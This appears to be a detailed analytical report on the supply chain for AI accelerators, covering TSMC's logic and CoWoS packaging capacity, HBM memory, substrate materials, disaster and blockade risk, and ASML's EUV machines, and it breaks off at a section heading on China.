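On TSMC's January earnings call, managers described the company's wafer supply as the main limit on AI, ahead of electricity, according to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple holding most of it. Advanced logic was a chokepoint with spare capacity in 2025, but it had since become a bottleneck as well.

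The best available capacity figures come from Taiwanese press reports of what TSMC told its suppliers, which 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, summarised in September:

| Wafers a month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 nm | Not reported | 90,000 | 110,000 |

TSMC says its annual 2 nm capacity will more than double in 2027. This can be true even if monthly capacity rises only from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers, because the production lines were still ramping up in 2026 and produced far less than 90,000 wafers a month for most of that year.

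TSMC is achieving some of the growth without new buildings, by converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm and sharing work between fabs. New buildings take longer. A 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and another there a year later. In March, SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years.

### The fabs in Arizona and Japan

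TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at a groundbreaking on 4 December, but TSMC told Reuters that it had not increased its commitment, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab 1 | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
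| Arizona fab 2 | 3 nm | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade, perhaps 2028 |
| Arizona fab 4 | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation began by July | No date |
| Arizona fab 5 | 2 nm or newer | Broke ground in December | No date |
| Arizona packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |
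| Kumamoto fab 1, Japan | Older processes | Running | Already in production |
| Kumamoto fab 2, Japan | 3 nm | In preparation | 2028 |

The first Arizona fab has done better than many people expected after its early labour problems. The City of Phoenix describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that TSMC expected its output to grow 80% this year. Builders completed the structure of the second fab in 2025, and volume production is planned for 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the date for moving machines into the second fab and September 2027 for the third. In October, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reported that the third fab could contribute as early as 2028.

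Nvidia dies made in Arizona still have to leave the state for packaging before anyone can use them. The first dies that TSMC's Arizona fab made for the GB300, a Blackwell-generation product, were flown to Taiwan, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). TSMC has not said which chips its Arizona packaging plant will handle. Until that plant or another qualified packager in the United States can do the work in volume, making accelerator dies in Arizona protects against the loss of a Taiwanese fab, but not against losing access to Taiwan altogether.

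Forecasts of the American share of advanced chip production vary widely, partly because they measure different things. TrendForce reported in February that Taiwan's economy ministry expects Taiwan to have 85% of production below 5 nm in 2030 and the United States 15%, shifting to 80% and 20% in 2036. Counting 3 nm production at Kumamoto would raise the overseas share by only one or two points. TrendForce itself forecasts that the United States will have about 28% of advanced capacity in 2030, according to SemiMedia. TrendForce has elsewhere defined "advanced" as 16 nm and below, which includes much of Intel's older capacity. The ministry's definition is more useful for current accelerators, though its forecast predates TSMC's extra $100 billion for Arizona.

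### What the earthquakes did

Several events have tested Taiwan's fabs. An earthquake in September 1999 cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park, then the centre of the industry, and shut it for six days. Memory prices tripled, according to BCG and SIA.

After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 3 April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The power stayed on, the buildings were sound and no EUV machine was damaged. TSMC scrapped an undisclosed number of wafers that were in process and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance.

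A weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, did more financial damage on 21 January 2025. It struck near Tainan, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips. Work resumed within days, but the company reported a loss of NT$5.3 billion after insurance. Press estimates of the number of scrapped wafers ranged from about 10,000 to more than 30,000, and TSMC again gave no count. Even 30,000 wafers would be little more than three days of the combined 3 nm and 2 nm output expected at the end of 2026.

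In both cases the loss was under 1% of a quarter's revenue. The fabs are evidently well prepared for strong shaking, and a government that treated every large earthquake as a supply emergency would raise many false alarms. But neither earthquake caused a long power cut or broke the machines that take longest to replace, and recovery from one that did either could take longer than three days.

### Estimates of a blockade or war

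A blockade of Taiwan could stop shipments of finished accelerators on the first day, whereas an earthquake takes weeks to reduce them. The blockade could also trap dies made in Arizona and sent to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan's fabs might stop soon afterwards, because the island imports nearly all its fuel.

Published estimates of the economic damage range from half a trillion dollars to ten trillion. BCG and SIA considered only chips. They assumed that Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, identified the devices that depended on them and added up the lost sales. In 2022, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated the trade and other activity at risk in a blockade, leaving out sanctions and knock-on effects. In 2023, the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimated the first-year fall in world output. Bloomberg Economics modelled both a blockade and a war in January 2024,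 combining the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, trade barriers and a financial shock.

| Estimate | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA | Foundries stop for one year | $490 billion of device makers' sales |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | About 5% of world output |
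| Bloomberg Economics | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

Most of the spread comes from what each group included. The lowest estimate covers only chips, while the highest also includes a collapse in trade between China and the West. Some of the figures measure sales and others measure output. Sales count a component again each time a firm resells it inside a larger product, but output does not. None of these figures measures how many accelerators the world would lose.

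The lowest estimate is also out of date. It assumed that Taiwan's foundries would lose $42 billion of revenue, which works out to a loss of about $12 for device makers per dollar lost by the foundries. TSMC alone took in $122.5 billion in 2025. At the old ratio, losing that revenue would cost device makers about $1.4 trillion, although the ratio has probably fallen as chips have come to make up more of the cost of an AI server.

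BCG and SIA also estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Both figures look optimistic given TSMC's expansion in Arizona, where it is spending $265 billion on 12 plants, some of them for packaging. Its first fab there took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production, even with help from Taiwan's engineers.

### Does the concentration protect Taiwan?

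The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack. The reasoning is that an attack would wreck China's electronics industry along with everyone else's, and would give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Bloomberg's war scenario supports the first point: China's output falls by almost 17%, against less than 7% for the United States. An invader also could not expect to capture working fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

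Sceptics reply that China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the chip industry, and that leaders willing to accept the other losses of a war would probably accept losing Taiwan's chips too. American export controls have also weakened the deterrent since 2022. China can no longer freely buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes, so it would lose less of that supply in a war, while American AI companies would lose more than ever. *Broken Nest* (2021), by the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, which makes sense only if economic dependence alone is not enough to deter China.

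The absence of a war so far can't settle whether Taiwan's chip industry deters China from attacking, because American military power and the difficulty of landing an army on Taiwan would also explain it. The sceptics have the stronger argument about AI chips specifically, because an industry that China is barred from using gives it little reason for restraint.

### Whether fabs abroad reduce the risk

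The US government wants much more of the industry in the United States. Under the trade and investment deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised at least $250 billion of direct investment in the US, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for the same amount. In return, the US capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and offered relief from any chip tariffs. A company building a US fab may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without chip duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once it is finished. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's July commitment to the deal.

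Taiwan is trying to keep its most advanced chipmaking at home. Officials there have described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC may use a process abroad only if it is at least two generations behind the company's best in Taiwan. Under the planned dates, Arizona would start making 2 nm chips in 2028, just as A14 production begins in Taiwan. That would satisfy the rule only if A16, the process between 2 nm and A14, counts as a separate generation.

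Taiwan also expects to keep most of the production volume. According to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), Trump predicted in July that the United States would reach half of the chip market, and Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that America could never match the 16 fabs and packaging plants TSMC was building or planning in Taiwan. Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist quoted in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026), expected less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029.

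Even 15% would help a good deal in an emergency. The four big accelerator designers used a smaller share of advanced logic than that in 2025, so a government that put AI ahead of phones could have kept their production at that year's level. Accelerators now need a much larger share, and Arizona can meet a smaller part of that need each year that AI demand grows faster than its capacity.

Some Taiwanese fear that each fab built abroad gives the United States less reason to defend them. If they are right, the overseas plants reduce the harm from losing Taiwan but make that loss somewhat more likely. The increase in likelihood should be small at the shares now forecast, because the United States would still depend on Taiwan for most of its leading-edge chips in 2030. The plants also don't reduce dependence on TSMC itself. A cyberattack or a flawed process could affect its fabs on both sides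 of the Pacific, and only Samsung, Intel or eventually Rapidus can provide a backup.

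## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

The Nvidia logic dies that TSMC makes in Arizona are flown to Taiwan for packaging, which connects them to the memory they need to work. The connections must be short and much denser than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging and memory both limited accelerator output in 2024 and 2025.

### How TSMC assembles an accelerator

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work.

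TSMC first makes the interposer, the finely wired layer that goes under the dies. In CoWoS-S, the older version, the interposer is a thin sheet of silicon with copper wiring on its surface and copper connections down through it. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell, replaces most of the silicon with an organic layer and keeps small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. An interposer needs no advanced transistors, so older machines can make it, and throwing away a faulty one costs little.

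Machines then set the logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer and join them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps. Resin fills the gaps, and TSMC cuts the wafer into separate units. Earlier tests catch most bad dies, but heat, pressure or a few bumps that fail to join can ruin good ones. The parts of a failed package are generally scrapped together, so mistakes from this point on are expensive. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean press figure of about $600 for one HBM4 stack. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so each scrapped package would waste about $4,800 of memory.

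Each unit then goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the fine connections far enough apart for a server board. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so large packages tend to warp, which can crack the joints. The last step is to test the finished package.

TSMC reports yields above 98% for packages of 5.5 reticles, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, 858 square millimetres. TSMC plans interposers of 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028. A standard wafer has enough area for at most 14 interposers of the current size, 8 of the 2027 size or 5 of the 2028 size, and some of that area is lost at the round edge. A customer that moved from 5.5 reticles to 14 would need almost three times as many CoWoS wafers for the same number of packages. Each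 package would do far more computing, but forecasts of CoWoS capacity in wafers are still a poor guide to the number of accelerators produced.

### How memory makers build an HBM stack

An HBM stack consists of layers of DRAM, the working memory used in computers, piled up to save space and shorten the wiring. The maker fabricates DRAM wafers with copper connections through them, grinds them thinner than a human hair and cuts them into dies. It then stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which carries data between the stack and the accelerator. SK hynix solders the stack together and fills the gaps between dies with liquid resin, while Samsung and Micron press a film between the dies.

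Small faults add up quickly in a tall stack. If each die bonds correctly 99% of the time, the share of good stacks is:

12 dies: 0.99¹² = 89%  
8 dies: 0.99⁸ = 92%

At 97% per die, the shares drop to 69% and 78%. One bad bond can waste every good die in the stack. HBM makers keep their actual yields secret. SK hynix told investors in October that its HBM4 yield had exceeded the target and that it had raised the target, but it gave no number, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

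HBM4 also created a new dependence on Taiwan. Its base die does more than in earlier generations, and SK hynix has TSMC make it, while Samsung and Micron make their own. If TSMC's fabs stopped, SK hynix would run out of base dies even if its own plants in South Korea were undamaged.

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projected that SK hynix would fall from about 59% of HBM output, measured in bits, to 50%, and that Samsung would rise from about 20% to 28%. If Micron, the third maker, produces the rest, the HHI would drop from about 4,300 to 3,800, still more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Samsung may have gained more. 권 and 박 wrote that the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But in October, Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* cited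 figures from Nomura, another investment firm, that gave SK hynix nearly half the market.

TechSoda argues that a place on Nvidia's list of certified suppliers now matters more than the ability to make more memory. Nvidia's behaviour suggests that the two are linked. It raised the speed it required of HBM4 in 2025, then lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in September 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) calculates that each data line now has to run at about 9.4 gigabits per second, down from 10.7. Nvidia gave no reason, but Nexithon Technologies thinks it wanted more of the available memory to qualify. This is plausible, because stacks too slow for the old requirement can now be used in Rubin.

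### Film, glass cloth and testers

Thin sheets of insulating film separate the copper layers in a substrate. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of this film, and substrate makers such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan build it into boards. Counterpoint Research forecast a 20% shortfall in these film-based substrates, with no output from new plants before 2027. The firm also expected prices to rise 3% to 5% a quarter in the first half of 2026.

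The substrate's core contains T-glass, a cloth of glass fibre that expands very little when heated and so keeps large packages flat. One Japanese company, Nittobo, has about 90% of the market, according to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026). In April, TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) forecast that the shortage of glass cloth would not ease before mid-2027. By June, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, expected shortages of high-end cloth to last through 2027.

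Alternatives are appearing, but some still depend on Nittobo. Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan will weave a fifth of Nittobo's speciality cloth by 2027, TrendForce reported, but this leaves Nittobo in control of the product. Taiwan Glass is a separate source, and CENS reported that it was expanding from four high-grade production lines to twelve. Asahi Kasei, another Japanese company, entered the market in April 2026. Nittobo is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant, but Tom's Hardware warned that the extra cloth would take years to reach the market. The same article listed copper foil, solder mask (a protective coating) and copper-clad laminate as materials that could run short next.

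Nittobo said in August that it had largely completed its planned price increases and, despite the shortage, had no more in mind, although it might reconsider if energy stayed expensive. TrendForce cited a report that the company wanted to keep prices stable to support its expansion and strengthen its position. A government that relied on price data would therefore see little sign of the shortage.

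Newer AI chips also need more time on test machines. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long as Hopper, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Only two companies, Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States, make most of the high-end test machines.

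### Finding the limiting input

An accelerator needs logic, packaging and memory in fixed proportions, so whichever of them runs out first sets the output. For one accelerator design:

output = packaging yield × the smallest of  
(a) logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator  
(b) CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer  
(c) HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

Suppose a designer sells an accelerator with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, roughly like Blackwell. The monthly quantities below are invented but plausible:

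| Input | Monthly supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 15,000 wafers × 60 dies × 70% yield ÷ 2 | 315,000 accelerators |
| Packaging | 20,000 wafers × 15 packages | 300,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 2,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 | 250,000 accelerators |

HBM is the limit. With a packaging yield of 95%, the designer ships 237,500 accelerators, and more logic wafers would add nothing.

If the memory makers deliver 25% more, or 2.5 million stacks, there is enough memory for 312,500 accelerators. Packaging then becomes the limit at 300,000, and the designer ships 285,000. Output rises by only 20%, and 100,000 stacks a month go into storage. More memory would not help until TSMC added packaging capacity. With 5% more capacity, TSMC could package 315,000 accelerators, and memory would again be the limit at 312,500.

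Accelerator output equals the smallest of the three inputs multiplied by the packaging yield, because a failed package wastes all three. In the original example, raising the yield from 95% to 98% would produce 7,500 more accelerators a month from the same wafers and memory.

The designer could also get more stacks by making each one shorter. Two million 12-die stacks contain 24 million memory dies, enough for three million 8-die stacks, though those would need a million more base dies. Packaging would again become the limit, and output would rise by the same 20% without a new memory fab. SK hynix says some of its customers are doing this, and 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* quotes its managers describing shorter stacks as a way to get more of them from the same total capacity. Each accelerator would have a third less memory if the dies stayed the same, but the managers expect larger-capacity dies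 in HBM4E, the next version, to make up much of the difference.

The limits on a chip designer's output depend on what it has been able to reserve, so two designers can face different limits in the same month. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that Nvidia had reserved wafers, packaging, T-glass, substrates and HBM early, while Google was slower to secure some components and ran short.

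### What the four big designers used

Epoch AI did a similar calculation for the whole industry. It used mainly company revenue to estimate how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, then multiplied those numbers by the amount of wafer and memory in each chip. It divided each total by the estimated supply of that component, and repeated the calculation with thousands of combinations of plausible inputs.

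In the first version, Epoch AI reported that the four used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic. A later version, which follows each quarter, puts the 2025 shares at about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for advanced logic. Epoch AI's May 2026 announcement put the packaging share at 80% to 85%.

The packaging figures mostly cover different periods, and 87% is the better figure for 2025 as a whole. According to the quarterly estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% as TSMC expanded. The announcement describes the period after this drop, while the 87% covers all of 2025, including the tight first quarter. The first version covered about November 2024 to November 2025, so it included more of the tightest months and used a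 lower estimate of total supply, 580,000 to 625,000 wafers compared with about 640,000 in the later version.

The four designers' share of HBM use, by contrast, rose from 64% to 68% by value during 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Blackwell needed much more memory per chip, and American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers, who had stocked up beforehand.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the 16% of packaging capacity outside the 84% share can include chips from designers it doesn't track, unused capacity and estimation errors. The types of CoWoS also aren't interchangeable. Inventories of the older CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L remained in short supply because of demand for Blackwell. This may explain why TrendForce wrote in April 2026 that CoWoS had been short since 2023, although Epoch AI found that the shortage eased in 2025.

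Epoch AI's annual figures agree well with outside estimates. For AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 55,000 wafers and JP Morgan 52,000. The widest gap is for Google, where Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000, though JP Morgan may have included chips for other companies. The quarterly figures are less reliable because they depend heavily on guesses about when the parts in Nvidia's inventory were used.

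No figures show whether the shares changed in 2026. A late-November copy of Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still ends with the fourth quarter of 2025.

The four designers' spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, HBM's share of component costs grew from 52% to 63%, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. The latest HBM share is uncertain, and Epoch AI's widest range for it is 54% to 73%.

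### How much CoWoS capacity there is

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and estimates for 2026 differ. Tom's Hardware cites a TrendForce figure of just over 106,000 wafers a month. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, gives 130,000 for the end of the year, based on Taiwanese press reports.

东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relayed a DIGITIMES report in July, helps explain the gap. Equipment makers said TSMC's CoWoS capacity was about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025, and that the company had originally planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 but was now heading for more than 130,000. The lower estimate may therefore reflect the old plan, or it may be an average for the year, since 100,000 is midway between 70,000 and 130,000.

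Forecasts for later years vary even more. The lowest comes from an unnamed Taiwanese broker quoted in 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*.

| Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 聯合新聞網 (broker) | None given | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 at year-end |
| 东方财富网 | Over 130,000 at year-end | Target of about 200,000; optimists expect 240,000–260,000 | None given |
| Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | Target of 227,000 | None given |
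| TecnoAndroid | 130,000 at year-end | None given | 260,000 at year-end |

DIGITIMES estimates that customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027, about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity grows steadily from 130,000 to 227,000 wafers during the year, it will average just under 180,000 and almost meet that demand. If the broker is right and it reaches only 180,000 by December, TSMC will be able to process about 1.86 million wafers over the year, 14% too few. A delay of a few months in new packaging lines could cause such a shortfall, and the tools alone take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

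TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July when answering a question about competition from Intel (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering a price rise of up to 20%, which the company has not confirmed. With packaging at 15% of component costs, even the full 20% rise would add only 3% to the total, which would matter little to an accelerator designer.

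### Memory sold out for years

HBM prices are a bigger worry. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in July that they could more than double. According to Korean press figures relayed by Hart, a stack of HBM4 would go from $600 to $1,300, which would raise the cost of memory for one Rubin GPU from $4,800 to $10,400. If HBM is 63% of component costs, this would increase total component costs by about 74%. Nvidia can afford the increase because its accelerators sell for several times what their components cost.

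Analysts were slow to see the shortage coming. In February, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecast slower growth in 2026 and reported that supply and demand were moving closer together. By August, TrendForce forecast a sharp rise in prices for 2027 after a pause in 2026. A government that relied on the February forecast would have had about six months to revise its plans before memory makers finished allocating their 2027 output.

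On 28 October SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that "sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. SK hynix (2026) says signed long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

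The demand figure is probably inflated too. *三大DRAM厂2027年产能传售罄 AI应用占近七成产能 手机及PC厂配额恐再减* (2026) reported that buyers typically receive 60% to 70% of the memory they request, which gives them a reason to request more than they need. But SK hynix requires deposits, which should discourage the worst exaggeration, and three years of near-full order books are strong evidence of a shortage even if some of that demand is exaggerated.

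New Korean plants will ease the memory shortage somewhat. SK hynix expects its M15X fab in Cheongju to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. It is also speeding up construction of fabs at Yongin and Cheongju, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. The finished buildings could sit partly empty if orders weaken, so their opening dates are a poor guide to how much memory they will produce.

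Phone and PC makers bear much of the shortage, because HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers and a gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer area. Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that the three big memory makers had largely allocated their 2027 capacity by August. The chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expected HBM and AI servers to take almost 70% of DRAM capacity that year. La Nación's *La producción mundial de chips de memoria para 2027 ya está vendida* linked the shortage to higher Xbox prices and delayed deliveries of Apple's MacBook Air.

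In an emergency, memory makers could use their phone and PC capacity for AI, but they would have to convert it first because ordinary DRAM dies lack the copper connections needed for stacking.

### Who else could package accelerators

DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators it forecasts for 2027. The alternatives are growing fast from a low base:

| Source | What it offers | Date | Wafers a month |
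|---|---|---|---|
| ASE, Taiwan | Packages similar to CoWoS | In production | 45,000 by end of 2027 |
| Amkor, United States | Packages similar to CoWoS | In production, mostly in Asia | 20,000 by end of 2027 |
| Intel | EMIB-T, which needs no interposer | 2027 | 15,000–20,000 in 2027; 40,000–45,000 in 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, United States | Interposers only | First half of 2028 | Not published |
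| TSMC, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Reportedly by 2028 | Not published |

ASE and Amkor mostly help TSMC indirectly, by packaging server processors so that TSMC has more capacity for accelerators. Orders for two of these processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, are driving their growth. DIGITIMES expects combined demand for this kind of packaging at the two firms to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level.

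Intel's EMIB-T packaging could replace CoWoS in some accelerators. It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate and places the logic and memory on top. TecnoAndroid considers it well suited to the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. Amazon is due to use a related version, EMIB-M, for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google is due to adopt EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU in the first half of 2028.

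EMIB-T avoids the interposer shortage but needs a more complex substrate, and substrates are already in short supply. Counterpoint Research lists it among the technologies that add to substrate complexity and warns that, as manufacturers embed more components in substrates, a single defective one can mean scrapping the whole package. Intel would also buy film and T-glass from the same few companies as everyone else.

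GlobalFoundries has a five-year, $2 billion contract to make interposers for TSMC in the United States. That averages $400 million a year, about 5% of what the four big designers spent on CoWoS in 2025. A packaging plant would still have to join the interposers to the dies and memory. Amkor broke ground on one in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. SK hynix has planned an HBM packaging plant in Indiana for the second half of 2028, but it would stack memory dies made in South Korea.

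If TSMC alone had to stop packaging at the end of 2027, ASE, Amkor and Intel together would have capacity for up to 85,000 wafers a month by these forecasts, about two-fifths of TSMC's target of at least 200,000. Much of that capacity would already be in use for server processors, and customers would need months to adapt and qualify their accelerators. An event that closed all of Taiwan would also remove most of ASE's capacity. Amkor and Intel would then have capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month, a fifth of TSMC's target. Some of Amkor's share would depend on whether its plants elsewhere in Asia could still ship.

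## Chipmaking machines, chemicals and refined minerals

TSMC prints the finest layers of its logic dies with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and memory makers increasingly use it too. They all buy the machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Fabs also often rely on only a few suppliers for chemicals and minerals, but past shortages have done less damage than people feared.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

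1. A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber.
2. A powerful laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.
3. A curved mirror collects the light, and more mirrors guide it to the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
4. The light bounces off the mask. Further mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
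5. The machine moves the wafer and prints the next area. Other machines then develop the photoresist and etch the pattern into the wafer.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten reflections. A machine with a weak light source would print too few wafers to pay for itself. ASML's current model handles up to 230 wafers an hour.

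### Why ASML has no rival

An industry consortium began commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC first used it for 5 nm chips in 2020. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Canon and Nikon of Japan failed to make EUV profitable, while ASML sustained more than a decade of expensive development with investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components.

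ASML has sole suppliers of its own. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company in which ASML owns a 24.9% stake, makes all of ASML's mirrors and lenses. ASML's *Strategic report* acknowledges that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of machines ASML can build. The mirrors take months to make and align, so a serious accident at Zeiss could delay new machines for a long time. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers that hit the tin in the light source. ASML bought Cymer, the American company that developed the light source, in 2013. ASML's contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else, so a rival with a good design would still have to find its own optics.

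ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said it would increase that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, to about 110. By October it no longer thought this would be enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. It was increasingly taking orders for 2028, so a chipmaker that orders now may wait one to two years.

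In July, the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines the bank expected ASML to make in 2027, but would need about 45 (marklapedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Faster machines could make up part of the shortfall. In early 2027, ASML plans to introduce a model that handles 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. If all 38 were the new model, they would do the work of about 43 current machines. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, which add capacity sooner than new machines.

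If ASML stopped shipping machines, the installed ones would keep running, so chip output would not fall at once. But new fabs would open late or half empty, and growth would stop. Losing ASML's service would do harm sooner, because tin gradually dirties the collecting mirror in EUV machines, other parts wear out, and few people outside ASML know how to make the repairs. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 30% of ASML's sales. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long a fab could run its EUV machines without ASML's help, and that would depend on the fab's stock of spare parts.

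The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April, would ban the servicing of certain older ASML machines at five Chinese chipmakers, as well as the sale of new ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The other machine makers

Fabs also need deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths and print the less demanding layers. The most capable kind, immersion DUV, puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML had 98.7% of that market in 2024 and Nikon had the rest, so chipmakers have almost no alternative supplier even for this older technology.

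Several American and Japanese companies dominate other steps. Among the American companies, Applied Materials specialises in adding thin layers of material, Lam Research in etching and KLA in finding defects. In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with photoresist for EUV and develop it afterwards, and Lasertec is the only seller of machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. According to Akimitsu, the five largest toolmakers account for 70% of all wafer-fab equipment, but some individual steps have only one practical supplier.

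These companies also depend on Chinese customers. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese state-owned firms' share of each major toolmaker's worldwide revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

### China's attempt to replace foreign machines

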